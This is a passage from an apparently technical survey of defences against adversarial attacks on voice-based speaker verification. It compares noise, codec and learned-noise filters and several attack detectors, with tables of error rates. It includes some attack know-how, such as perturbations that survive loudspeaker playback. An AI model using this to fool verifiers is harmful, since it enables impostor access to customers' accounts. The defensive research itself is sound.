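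Added noise probably weakens the attack, even though the perturbation is still in the recording, because the verifier's features are logarithms of the energy in each frequency band. An attack that is faint overall can still be stronger than the speech in a quiet band, where it changes the logarithm a lot. Suppose such a band has an energy of 1 and the perturbation adds 3. The natural logarithm rises from 0 to 1.39. If the filter also adds noise with an energy of 100, the perturbation raises the total from 101 to 104, and the logarithm rises by only 0.03 instead of the 1.39 the attacker planned for.

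This protection depends on the attacker computing the perturbation without the noise. Plain noise does much worse against an adaptive attacker, as a later section describes.

The DAP paper already contained evidence that plain noise could do nearly as well as diffusion. Bai, Zhang and Li compared noise at five strengths with two versions of DAP, trained for 1,000 and 80,000 iterations, on 1,000 trials under 50-step attacks on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier. The table gives the EERs.

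| Filter | Clean | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 91.68% | 92.13% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.002 | 1.16% | 23.19% | 6.58% |
| Noise, 0.005 | 1.55% | 5.61% | 2.90% |
| Noise, 0.01 | 2.28% | 3.73% | 2.48% |
| Noise, 0.02 | 3.68% | 4.76% | 3.87% |
| Noise, 0.05 | 9.73% | 9.52% | 9.73% |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.51% | 3.34% | 2.32% |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.25% | 7.09% | 2.07% |

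With noise of 0.01, the verifier's EER under PGD was 0.39 points higher than with the briefly trained DAP, but its EER on clean speech was slightly lower. A second series of tests varied the number of attack steps. On the ECAPA-TDNN, the same noise did better than DAP against PGD attacks of 10 and 20 steps and against every BIM attack. DAP did better against PGD attacks of 50 and 100 steps. At 50 steps, the EER was 4.29% with DAP and 4.98% with noise. DAP also did better in every test on a second verifier, a small ResNet.

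DAP's clearer advantage was on clean speech. After long training it raised the clean EER by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for noise of 0.01. But the longer training doubled the EER under PGD.

The strength of the noise matters a lot. At 0.002, nearly a quarter of decisions under PGD were still wrong, and at 0.05 the noise itself caused almost all the errors. Strength may also explain why noise followed by a vocoder raised a verifier's clean EER nearly tenfold in the earlier experiment by Joshi and colleagues. Their noise was presumably much stronger, because they wanted to resist perturbations up to a tenth of full scale. Training matters too, and Bai, Zhang and Li probably helped their verifier tolerate a little extra noise by mixing background sounds and reverberation into its training speech.

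### Codecs as filters

A neural audio codec is a pair of networks that compress audio for transmission and restore it afterwards. The encoder turns each short stretch of the recording into a vector. The codec compares this vector with those in a stored list, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. Most codecs repeat this several times, each time encoding the error left by the previous codebook. The decoder looks up the entries and generates a waveform from them.

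Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, argued that this rounding should discard a perturbation, because codecs keep only essential information and attackers design perturbations to be inaudible. If a codebook had the entries 0, 1 and 2, a value of 1.1 that an attacker had raised to 1.3 would still round to 1, which would remove the perturbation. But a value of 1.45 raised to 1.55 would round to 2 instead of 1, enlarging the attacker's change. More codebooks make the rounding finer, which preserves more of both the voice and the perturbation.

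Chen and colleagues mainly used codecs to detect attacks, but they also measured how well the codecs work as filters. They attacked an x-vector-type verifier with BIM at three perturbation limits. The table gives the EER with the two codecs they selected from 15 variants and with the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder.

| Filter | Clean | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 74.05% | 90.57% | 95.65% |
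| Descript Audio Codec | 3.32% | 15.84% | 29.31% | 40.75% |
| FunCodec | 3.45% | 27.93% | 50.97% | 66.16% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.39% | 30.37% | 52.20% | 65.75% |

All three added only about half a percentage point to the EER on clean speech. The Descript codec removed much more of the attack than the vocoder did, but it still left more than 15% of decisions wrong at the lowest limit and 40.75% at the highest. Chen and colleagues plotted different codecs' errors on clean speech against their errors under attack, and none kept both low.

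### Learning what noise to add

If random noise provides most of the protection, a network might be able to produce noise that protects better. Bai and colleagues developed this idea into the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP). Positive-incentive noise makes a task easier, in this case by weakening the perturbation while keeping the features that identify the speaker.

PnP passes the recording $x$ through a network with the DiffWave architecture, which outputs a waveform $f(x)$. PnP scales this waveform to a fixed length, which gives $u$, and mixes it with Gaussian noise $e$:

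$$u = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2}, \qquad n(x) = \lambda u + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,e.$$

The factor $\lambda$ was 0.7, which gives the two parts nearly equal weights. The printed formula can't be the whole calculation, because it scales the predicted part to a length of 1, while Gaussian noise for a three-second recording has a length of about 219. The predicted part would then have almost no effect, so the software presumably rescales it.

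PnP then adds the mixture to the recording in the same way as the noising step of a diffusion model:

$$\hat{x} = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n(x).$$

This version, called PnP-Diff, normally uses one step of noise. A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, adds $n(x)$ to the recording without these weights.

For training, Bai and colleagues paired clean recordings $x$ with attacked versions $x_{\text{adv}}$ of them, filtered both, and scored each result against the clean recording. The verifier's weights stayed fixed. The loss is

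$$\phi\big(s(x,\hat{x})\big) + \phi\big(s(x,\hat{x}_{\text{adv}})\big) + \gamma\Big(\|n(x)\|_2^2 + \|n(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\Big), \qquad \phi(s)=\max(0,\,m-s),$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score and $m$ was 0.9 for PnP-Diff. If the filtered clean recording scores 0.95 and the filtered attacked one scores 0.70, the first term is zero and the second is 0.20. Training then concentrates on the attacked recording, because a match above 0.9 counts as good enough. The last term, with a small weight $\gamma$, discourages loud noise.

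The filters described earlier that learn from pairs of clean and attacked speech are trained to restore the original recording. PnP's output only has to produce the right embedding, so it can sound noisier than the attacked recording and still have a low loss.

The perturbations came from a 50-step PGD attack on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier, using speech from the VoxCeleb1 development set. The verifier didn't change, so one set of attacked recordings was enough, whereas adversarial training needs new recordings after every update.

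### The common test of 2026

Bai and colleagues ran PnP and the earlier filters on the same 4,000 trials and the same ECAPA-TDNN verifier. The white-box attackers knew the verifier but ignored the filter, and all their attacks ran for 50 steps. The table gives EERs, except in the last column, which shows how often the query-only attack FAKEBOB got an impostor accepted at a fixed threshold.

| Filter | Clean | MI-FGSM | PGD, Euclidean norm | PGD, maximum norm | FAKEBOB success |
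|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 75.75% | 70.60% | 76.60% |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | 21.85% | 15.10% | 6.40% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 3.55% | 3.75% | 2.87% |
| Noise, 0.005 | 2.20% | 4.75% | 3.80% | 3.75% | 4.07% |
| Noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 3.35% | 3.60% | 3.13% |
| Noise, 0.02 | 4.35% | 5.30% | 5.00% | 5.15% | 2.53% |
| Descript Audio Codec | 1.70% | 18.85% | 16.45% | 13.45% | 3.33% |
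| SpeechTokenizer (codec) | 2.50% | 9.85% | 8.65% | 7.40% | 5.67% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.65% | 8.25% | 8.30% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 6.15% | 5.75% | 3.07% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 3.55% | 3.50% | 3.40% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 3.40% | 3.35% | 2.40% |

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave a slightly lower EER than AudioPure under all three white-box attacks. On clean speech the two differed by one trial of each kind. An operator worried only about attackers who don't know about the filter therefore has little reason to run AudioPure's denoiser.

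PnP-Diff improved on plain noise mainly for honest users. Under the white-box attacks it did about as well as noise of 0.01, but its clean EER was 1.75% instead of 2.95%, or 24 fewer errors in every 2,000 trials of each kind. An operator can't get the same result by turning the plain noise down, because at 0.005 it was worse than PnP-Diff in every column.

The weighting in PnP-Diff seems to matter as much as the learning. PnP-Gaussian also has a trained network, but it did worse than plain noise of 0.01 on clean speech and under all three white-box attacks. PnP-Diff and PnP-Gaussian also differed in training attacks and margin, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

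The codecs show the expected effect of coarser rounding. At the settings listed by Chen and colleagues, the Descript codec uses 6 kilobits per second, SpeechTokenizer 4 and AcademiCodec 2, though the codecs also differ in design and training. In this test, as the rate fell, the clean EER rose from 1.70% to 2.50% and then 5.35%, while the EER under MI-FGSM dropped from 18.85% to 9.85% and then 8.65%. Plain noise of 0.005 did better than both SpeechTokenizer and AcademiCodec on clean speech and under every white-box attack.

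A filter that lowers everyone's scores will block more impostors at a fixed threshold, but it will also reject more rightful users. Bai and colleagues don't give false rejection rates at the threshold used for FAKEBOB, so their results don't show how much of each filter's success against that attack came from lower scores overall. AcademiCodec shares the lowest attack success rate, 2.40%, but has the highest clean EER in the table.

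### Training on one attack and one verifier

PnP was trained on attacks, so it could overfit to them, an objection Wu and colleagues made to earlier filters of this kind. The common test provides some evidence against this. The only attack in PnP-Diff's training data was Euclidean-norm PGD, but PnP-Diff worked about equally well against maximum-norm PGD, nearly as well against MI-FGSM, and well against FAKEBOB, which has no access to exact gradients.

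The filter also worked with three verifiers that were not used to train it. Bai and colleagues computed new 50-step MI-FGSM perturbations for each verifier.

| Verifier | Clean, no filter | Attacked, no filter | Clean, PnP-Diff | Attacked, PnP-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25% | 69.35% | 1.75% | 4.45% |
| CAM++ | 0.85% | 65.20% | 1.20% | 2.90% |
| ResNet | 0.70% | 69.95% | 1.00% | 0.70% |
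| SimAMResNet | 0.20% | 57.45% | 0.35% | 0.70% |

The EERs under attack were lower on the three unfamiliar verifiers than on the one used in training, which is encouraging for an operator who wants to replace a verifier without retraining the filter. The result is weaker evidence that the learned noise transfers, because about half of the noise PnP adds is random and would work on any verifier. Bai and colleagues report no results for plain noise on these three verifiers, so we don't know how much the network contributed.

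An operator can also run a denoiser after PnP-Diff. AudioPure's denoiser barely changed the error rates, and one that Bai and colleagues trained on PnP's own noise raised the EER under MI-FGSM from 4.45% to 5.45%. Denoising is meant to improve the sound, which matters if people or other software will use the filtered recording.

### Why DAP's results vary so much

In the common test, DAP had the lowest clean EER of any filter but gave the least protection against the white-box attacks. Its own paper had reported an EER of only 4.29% under 50 steps of PGD, but *MDD* reported a much higher EER for DAP under attack in 2025, before the common test. All three studies used an ECAPA-TDNN verifier.

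| Study | DAP's training speech | Clean EER with DAP | EER under PGD, no filter | EER under PGD, with DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023 | VoxCeleb2, with PGD attacks | 1.25% or 2.51% | 98.67% | 4.29% |
| *MDD*, 2025 | LibriSpeech, then attacked VoxCeleb1 | 31.2% | 73.2% | 31.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2026 | attacked VoxCeleb1 | 1.65% | 75.75% | 21.85% |

The clean figures for 2023 come from the separate test of the two DAP versions on 1,000 trials, where the EERs under PGD were 7.09% and 3.34% respectively.

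In the 2025 comparison, DAP's EER was almost the same with and without an attack, so nearly all the errors came from damage to the speech. DAP was first trained on LibriSpeech, which is much cleaner and less varied than VoxCeleb. The codecs in that comparison had the same problem. The Descript codec gave a clean EER of 33.0% after it was retrained under the same conditions as the Mask Diffusion Detector, which was also trained on LibriSpeech, while the publicly available version gave 1.70% in 2026. The 31.4% therefore shows the effect of unsuitable training data on DAP and gives little information about how well it removes perturbations.

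The 2026 result has a different cause. DAP preserved clean speech well but left much of the attack in place. It was trained on VoxCeleb1, which is far smaller than the VoxCeleb2 collection used in 2023. Training length may also have contributed. In 2023, longer training lowered the clean EER but raised the EER under PGD, perhaps because a network that reproduces its input more faithfully also reproduces more of the perturbation. If the 2023 experiments included a noising step, leaving it out later would have removed an important source of protection.

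The attacks differed too. In 2026, DAP's EER was 21.85% under Euclidean-norm PGD and 15.10% under maximum-norm PGD, so the choice of norm can account for several points. It is unclear which norm the 2023 attack used. Bai, Zhang and Li describe it as a Euclidean-norm attack but give a bound of 30, the same as for their maximum-norm attack, whereas the Euclidean bound in 2026 was 6,400. On a three-second recording, a Euclidean bound of 30 would allow a typical change of only 0.14 units per sample, which could hardly have raised the EER to 98.67%. The attack was probably closer to a maximum-norm one. It did more damage to the undefended verifier than either of the later attacks.

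Adding plain noise gave much steadier results because it needs no training. With noise at a standard deviation of 0.01, the EER under 50-step PGD was 3.73% and 4.98% in the two 2023 series and 3.35% in 2026.

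## Can a classifier trained on attacks recognise new ones?

An attack detector rejects recordings that look perturbed and, unlike a filter, does not alter the audio. The most direct way to build a detector is to train a classifier on clean and attacked speech. Such classifiers detect nearly all attacks of the kinds in their training data, but on other kinds their results range from good to no better than guessing.

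### A detector for two attacks

In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) made what they describe as the first attempt to protect a verifier with a separate detection network. The detector takes the same grid of 24 MFCCs per window as the verifier, so an attacker who edits those features directly still has to get them past the detector. It is modelled on VGG, an image-recognition network built from stacked small filters. Four convolutional layers respond to local irregularities in the grid, and a pooling layer like the one in a speaker embedding network summarises their outputs. The final layers turn this summary into two scores, one for clean input and one for attacked input.

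The experiment used the 40 VoxCeleb1 test speakers. For each attack setting, Li and colleagues made one attacked version of each recording, which gave about 4,500 clean and 4,500 attacked examples. They trained the classifier on 30 speakers and tested it on the other ten. The attacks were BIM, which makes small changes to the whole feature grid, and JSMA, which makes larger changes to a few values.

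The table gives the detector's EER, the error rate at the threshold where it flags clean recordings at the same rate as it misses attacked ones.

| Attack in the test | Trained on BIM | Trained on JSMA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.18% | 10.15% | 0.46% |
| JSMA | 50.55% | 0.46% | 0.92% |

The detector was almost perfect on familiar attacks, and training it on both attacks reduced its accuracy very little. But when trained only on BIM, it did no better than chance against JSMA. Its accuracy at the normal threshold was 48.61%, the same as in two other failed tests. That is probably the share of clean recordings in the test set, in which case the detector labelled every recording clean.

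The 10.15% in the other direction is also less useful than it looks, because reaching it requires adjusting the threshold to the new attack's scores, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. At the normal threshold, the detector trained on JSMA was only 57.73% accurate on BIM. If it labelled every clean recording correctly, it caught about 18% of the attacks.

### The trace an algorithm leaves

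BIM changes far more of the values in the grid than JSMA does. Li and colleagues ran BIM for five steps, each a fifth of the permitted change. With a bound of 0.3, each step moves a value up or down by 0.06, so after five steps the value ends up 0.06, 0.18 or 0.30 from where it started. Every value therefore changes unless a gradient is exactly zero. JSMA leaves about 96% of the values in a three-second recording unchanged.

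A detector can learn any pattern that separates the two classes in its training examples. If all the attacked examples come from BIM, a faint roughness across the whole grid is enough to separate them, and the network need not learn anything else about attacks. JSMA produces isolated jumps instead of that roughness. These jumps may resemble the sharp differences that BIM creates between some neighbouring values, which would explain why training on JSMA helped more with BIM than the reverse.

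The strength of the training attacks also affects whether a detector recognises new ones. A detector trained on BIM attacks with a perturbation bound of 0.3 was more than 99.8% accurate on attacks with bounds of 1.0 and 2.0. A detector trained at 2.0 was 87.01% accurate at 1.0 and apparently detected no attacks at 0.3, even though those attacks raised the x-vector system's EER from 5.97% to 39.87%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on small perturbations.

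Detection accuracy also depends on which verifier was attacked. A detector trained on attacks against the i-vector system was over 99% accurate on attacks against the x-vector system but only 72.45% accurate on those against the r-vector system. Its EER on the r-vector attacks was only 6.27%, so the scores separated the two classes well but the threshold was in the wrong place. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may matter more than the embedding network, because the i-vector and x-vector systems both used PLDA, while the r-vector system used cosine scoring.

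### Attack signatures

A detector can learn more if its training labels specify the type of attack instead of only marking the recording as attacked. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) used such labels in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, as part of a programme by DARPA, the US military research agency, to identify the tools behind an attack. They trained the kind of network that produces speaker embeddings to classify attack types instead of speakers. The resulting embedding, which they call an attack signature, has only ten numbers.

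Their examples were much more varied than Li and colleagues'. They perturbed waveforms with eight attacks (FGSM, iterative FGSM, and three versions each of PGD and Carlini–Wagner) and drew the settings at random, with bounds from 0.0003% to 3% of full scale. They kept only the examples that changed the speaker network's prediction.

In a test with attacks on speaker identification, the signature network correctly classified 90.2% of recordings, with "clean" counted as one of the classes. Many of its mistakes were between closely related attacks, such as two versions of PGD, and would not affect detection. It labelled only 0.9% to 2.8% of each attack type as clean and 1.2% of clean recordings as attacked. When Villalba and colleagues applied the same network to attacks on verification, it labelled 1.4% to 4.5% of each type as clean and 5.9% of clean recordings as attacked. The second test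 used speakers who were not in the training data, which may account for the extra false alarms.

Signatures also offer a way to deal with attacks that have no class of their own. An operator can store the signatures of known attacks and compare a new recording with them, much as a verifier compares voices. A PLDA model estimates how much more likely the new signature $t$ and the stored signatures $A_i$ of class $i$ are if they belong to the same class than if they don't. The score for "unknown attack" is

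$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(t,A_i\mid\text{same})}{P(t,A_i\mid\text{different})}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of known classes. Suppose there are three classes and the ratios are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.2 and the score is 1.6, so the recording resembles nothing on file. If the first ratio were 30, the average would be 10.1 and the score −2.3, which points to a known class.

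Villalba and colleagues tested this by leaving all Carlini–Wagner attacks out of the training data. The system separated new attacks from known ones with an EER of 19% when every test recording was an attack, but the EER rose to 37.3% when the test also included clean speech. When the signatures were used to decide whether two recordings contained the same attack algorithm, the EER was 12.6% for known attacks and 41.5% for new ones.

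The network also failed on attacks against a different kind of system, a speech recogniser. It assigned the right class in 5% of cases and labelled about half of the attacked files as clean.

### Estimating the perturbation first

Most of what a signature network receives is speech, which has nothing to do with the attack. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, removed it. They trained a denoising network on pairs of attacked and clean recordings, much like the filters that learn from attacked speech, but kept the part that a filter throws away. If $x'$ is the input and $\hat{x}$ the denoiser's estimate of the clean recording, the estimated perturbation is

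$$\hat{\delta} = x' - \hat{x},$$

and the signature network classifies $\hat{\delta}$.

During training, developers have the clean and attacked versions of every recording, so they can subtract one from the other to get the exact perturbation. The signature network worked better when it was trained on exact perturbations and used estimates only in operation than when it used estimates throughout. The table compares this method with computing signatures from the whole recording. As before, the new attacks were Carlini–Wagner.

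| Task | Whole recording | Estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a known attack (accuracy) | 92.23% | 96.30% |
| Matching two known attacks (EER) | 8.88% | 5.14% |
| Matching two new attacks (EER) | 36.53% | 29.01% |
| Telling new attacks from known ones, no clean speech (EER) | 21.36% | 9.06% |
| The same with clean speech included (EER) | 42.86% | 37.99% |

The paper's main result for new attacks, 9.06%, applies only if something else has already established that the recording is an attack, which a bank doesn't know when a call comes in. The relevant figure for a detector working alone is 37.99%.

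Oddly, the estimated perturbations gave a lower EER on this task (9.06%) than the exact ones (17.04%). The denoiser used in this test had not been trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks either. Joshi and colleagues speculate that it handles unfamiliar perturbations badly and that its characteristic errors make them stand out from the known ones. This doesn't help much in distinguishing Carlini–Wagner attacks from clean speech, perhaps because Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that works, leaving little for the denoiser to find.

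### Leaving out one attack at a time

Recognising that an attack is new proved harder than detecting that speech has been attacked. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) returned to the simpler task of detection. They kept the denoiser and trained a classifier to separate clean speech from attacked speech. The attacked speech came from four algorithms, each aimed at four speaker networks. They retrained the classifier four times, leaving out one algorithm each time. The table gives the resulting EERs, with clean recordings included in every test.

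| Attack left out of training | EER on that attack | EER on all four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.89% |
| FGSM | 4.46% | 8.06% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 5.12% | 7.92% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm | 9.50% | 8.94% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean norm | 14.68% | 10.67% |

These results are far better than the 50.55% from 2020. A classifier can recognise a new attack if it resembles the known attacks more than clean speech, and training on several algorithms makes that more likely. Leaving FGSM or maximum-norm PGD out of the training data did no measurable harm, and the EER on all four attacks was slightly lower.

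But FGSM and the two versions of PGD all follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, so a detector tested on one of them had still been trained on the other two. Carlini–Wagner, the only one of the four attacks built on a different principle, had the highest EER. The experiment did not include JSMA, which had defeated the earlier detector. It is therefore good evidence that a detector can recognise a variation on a familiar method, but weaker evidence that it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

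A second classifier identified which of the four networks the attacker had targeted in 72.28% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This could help an investigator, but it also means that a detector can come to depend on the verifiers used to make its training examples, as Li and colleagues had found. Joshi and colleagues left attack algorithms out of the training data but not verifiers, so their EERs may be too low for an attack computed on an unfamiliar model.

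### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

All these detectors received the attacked file exactly as the attacker had made it, which is called an over-the-line attack. If a device takes input only through a microphone, the attacker has to play the file aloud. This is called an over-the-air attack, and its result depends on the loudspeaker, the microphone and the room. Earlier experiments were hard to reproduce because they used different equipment, so *AdvSV* (2023) introduced a collection of re-recorded attacks on VoxCeleb1 speech.

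Playback changes a perturbation because the loudspeaker weakens some frequencies more than others, background noise can be louder than the perturbation, and echoes add delayed copies. At 6,000 hertz a sound wave is about 5.7 centimetres long, so an echo that travels 2.9 centimetres further arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels the direct sound. The attacker has computed whether to raise or lower each sample, and small shifts like this can undo that pattern.

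In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for a much larger successor, AdvSV 2.0. It has about 628,000 attacked recordings, totalling 800 hours, based on audiobook speech by 5,669 people from the Libri-Light collection. The attacks target four verifiers, one at a time and in groups of three. Only about 7% are direct attacks. They played the rest through three loudspeakers costing \$50 to \$300 and re-recorded them on three phones, in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker.

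Another version of the attacks compensates in advance for the effects of playback, using a network that simulates the loudspeaker and the phone. The table shows how often each verifier accepted an impostor at a fixed threshold. RawNet3 learns its features from the waveform, while ECAPA-TDNN uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

| Verifier | Models the attacker used | Direct | Played back | Played back, with simulation |
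|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | the same verifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | three others | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| RawNet3 | the same verifier | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet3 | three others | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

Playback alone is therefore not a defence. It made no difference to the white-box attack on the ECAPA-TDNN, although the conditions favoured the attacker, with a quiet studio and a perturbation bound of a hundredth of full scale, about ten times Bai and colleagues' limit. Only the white-box attack on RawNet3 lost most of its effectiveness. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RawNet3's features, which are learned from the raw waveform and are more sensitive to playback than MFCCs. Perturbations that had to fool three verifiers at once survived playback much better, presumably because they rely less on the fine details of any one verifier.

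### A detector with no attacks in its training data

Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible perturbation, so their detector, CODA-OCC, learns only what clean speech looks like. This is called one-class classification. A network $f$ turns each recording $x_i$ into a vector, and training looks for a small sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$ that contains the vectors of clean speech:

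$$\min\; R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big\{0,\ \|f(x_i)-c\|^2 - R^2\big\}.$$

If the radius is 2, a clean recording at a distance of 3 from the centre adds 9 − 4 = 5 to the sum over the $n$ recordings, and one inside the sphere adds nothing. In operation, the detector flags any recording that falls outside the sphere.

CODA-OCC refines this in two ways. First, it trains a separate sphere on the output of each of several layers of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, and keeps the centres apart so that the different kinds of information in the layers don't merge. Second, it fits one sphere to the audiobooks in Libri-Light and another to the YouTube clips in VoxCeleb2, and pulls the two together, because the recordings differ so much that a detector trained on one dataset may mistake the other for an attack.

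The baseline in the table is a detector that measures how much a verifier's score changes after re-synthesis, a method covered in the next section. None of the detectors' listed training data includes attacked speech.

| Detector | EER | Clean Libri-Light flagged | Clean VoxCeleb2 flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-shift baseline | 19.8% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| One sphere, Libri-Light only | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
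| With a sphere per layer | 18.1% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| With VoxCeleb2 alignment | 13.5% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| CODA-OCC (both) | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

The simplest version flagged two thirds of clean YouTube recordings from VoxCeleb2. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as an attack will also reject honest users whose recordings are unfamiliar. CODA-OCC flagged only one in five, but this was still slightly more than the baseline, even though its training data included other speakers from VoxCeleb2.

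In one sense every attack, verifier and device in this test was new to CODA-OCC. However, the 11.2% covers all of them, so it could hide a device or verifier on which the detector does badly. The test covers many devices, but all its attacks are versions of PGD, a single family of algorithms. Wang and colleagues also chose the final model by its EER on validation data. They list only clean validation data, but computing an EER requires attacked speech, so some attacks may have influenced the choice.

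More than 90% of the attacked test recordings had gone through a loudspeaker and a phone, and the clean ones had not. A detector could therefore classify many of them correctly by recognising the sound of playback, without responding to the perturbation. The test did not include clean speech re-recorded on the same equipment, which would have shown whether this happened. An operator may be happy to reject all replayed speech, but that is the job of a spoofing detector, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who submits a file directly.

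The other recent detector that needs no attack examples, *MDD*, was tested only against PGD, so its results also don't show how well such detectors handle other attack algorithms. Adding attack examples to one-class training may not solve this. For synthetic speech, *Learning Tight Rejection Boundaries without Negatives for Strict One-Class Audio Deepfake Detection* argues that such examples pull the boundary towards their particular flaws and make new attacks harder to detect.

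### Known tools and regular retraining

A classifier trained on attacks is most useful when attackers rely on published tools. An operator can run those tools against its own verifier at many strengths, including the weakest that still work, and train the classifier on the results. Covering an extra attack can reduce accuracy only slightly, as Li and colleagues' detector for both BIM and JSMA shows. Adding the classifier also leaves the verifier unchanged.

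The operator has to repeat the work when a new attack tool appears, and probably also when replacing the verifier. Generating the examples takes a lot of computation, so Villalba and colleagues used a small speaker network. They and their successors needed about 190,000 successful attacks for their training set.

Retraining also requires the operator to know about the new attack. A recording that passes both the detector and the verifier looks like an ordinary successful login, so the operator may not discover the attack until a customer reports fraud. Until then, the classifier gives little protection against a very different method, and the operator needs a second defence that doesn't depend on examples of the attack. Once investigators have a few recordings, signatures can help them identify the tool used, provided the network has already been trained to recognise it.

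## Can attacked speech be detected by how much its score moves?

If a filter changes clean speech only slightly but removes much of a perturbation, filtering will barely move the verifier's score for a clean recording but will move the score for an attacked one a long way. A detector can refuse any recording whose score moves too far, and setting it up requires no examples of attacks. In several experiments such detectors caught well over 90% of attacks, but none of the attackers knew about the detector.

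### The threshold rule

The system scores the recording as usual, which gives $s$. It then re-processes the recording, for example with a vocoder, scores the result, which gives $s'$, and computes the score shift

$$d = |s - s'|.$$

The absolute value of the score change matters because attacks can raise or lower a score. Re-processing lowers an impostor's score if an attack has inflated it, and raises a legitimate user's score if a perturbation has reduced it.

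In this invented example, a bank's verifier accepts scores of 0.45 or more, and its detector flags any recording whose score shifts by more than 0.08 after re-processing. A customer's clean recording scores 0.72 before re-processing and 0.69 afterwards. The shift is only 0.03, so the detector doesn't flag it and the verifier accepts the customer. An impostor's attacked recording scores 0.85 before and 0.55 afterwards. The shift is 0.30, so the system rejects it. A filter alone would have let the impostor in, because 0.55 is still above the verifier's threshold.

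To set the detection threshold $\tau$, the operator chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and measures the shift on a collection of clean recordings:

$$\frac{\text{number of clean recordings with } d > \tau}{\text{number of clean recordings}} = \text{chosen false-alarm rate}.$$

With 1,000 clean recordings and a rate of 1%, the threshold $\tau$ falls between the tenth and eleventh largest shifts. At a rate of 0.1%, $\tau$ would depend on a single recording, so a strict threshold needs many clean recordings. The vocoder study by Wu and colleagues used this rule, as did most later work.

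The collection also has to resemble the speech the system will receive. Bai and colleagues warn that the right threshold may vary between verifiers and kinds of speech. In Wang and colleagues' loudspeaker experiments, for example, the score-shift baseline flagged clean YouTube clips more than three times as often as clean audiobook recordings.

### Why a stronger attack can be easier to catch

If an attack raises a score by $a$ and re-processing undoes a share $r$ of that rise, the score shifts by about $r \times a$. When re-processing undoes half the rise, an attack that adds 0.40 to the score produces a shift of 0.20, and one that adds 0.80 produces a shift of 0.40. The stronger attack is easier to catch as long as $r$ doesn't fall faster than $a$ rises.

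Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *LMD*, tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, in which the attacker chooses how far the score must exceed the verifier's threshold. They re-processed the speech with a vocoder and used an ECAPA-TDNN as the verifier. Attacks that only had to reach the threshold were the hardest to detect, with an EER of 11.6%. The EER fell to 2.7% when the attack had to exceed the threshold by 0.2, and to 0.3% when it had to exceed it by 0.5.

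The vocoder study shows the same trend for BIM attacks, with one exception. Wu and colleagues attacked all 37,720 VoxCeleb1 test trials under four limits on how much each sample could change. The table gives the share of attacks caught when the detector flagged 5% of clean recordings.

| Re-processing | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 89.33% | 97.30% | 98.82% | 99.76% |
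| Griffin–Lim, from the full spectrogram | 71.29% | 84.64% | 88.30% | 89.12% |
| Griffin–Lim, from mel bands | 68.07% | 85.37% | 91.33% | 95.39% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 68.57% | 61.56% | 51.29% | 34.54% |

Stronger attacks were harder to detect with Gaussian smoothing. Smoothing probably left so much of a strong perturbation in place that the recording fooled the verifier both before and after smoothing, and the score barely moved.

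However, a re-processing step that filters attacks poorly can still help detect them. At the highest limit, the vocoder reduced the verifier's EER only from 99.33% to 87.58%, so it was almost useless as a filter, but it moved the scores far enough for the detector to catch nearly every attack. A detector needs a re-processing step that changes clean scores little and attacked scores clearly, even if the attacked scores end up on the wrong side of the verifier's threshold.

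### Repeated passes through a self-supervised filter

The first of these detectors used the TERA filter, which learns to restore corrupted speech features. In their longer 2021 study, Wu and colleagues scored each recording without the filter and again after each of nine passes through it, which gave ten scores. They then measured how much the scores varied with a statistical moment. For $N$ scores $s_n$ with mean $\bar{s}$, the moment of order $k$ is

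$$m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n-\bar{s})^k,$$

and the detector flags the recording if the absolute value of $m_k$ is too large. The second-order moment is the variance. Odd orders measure how lopsided the scores are around their mean.

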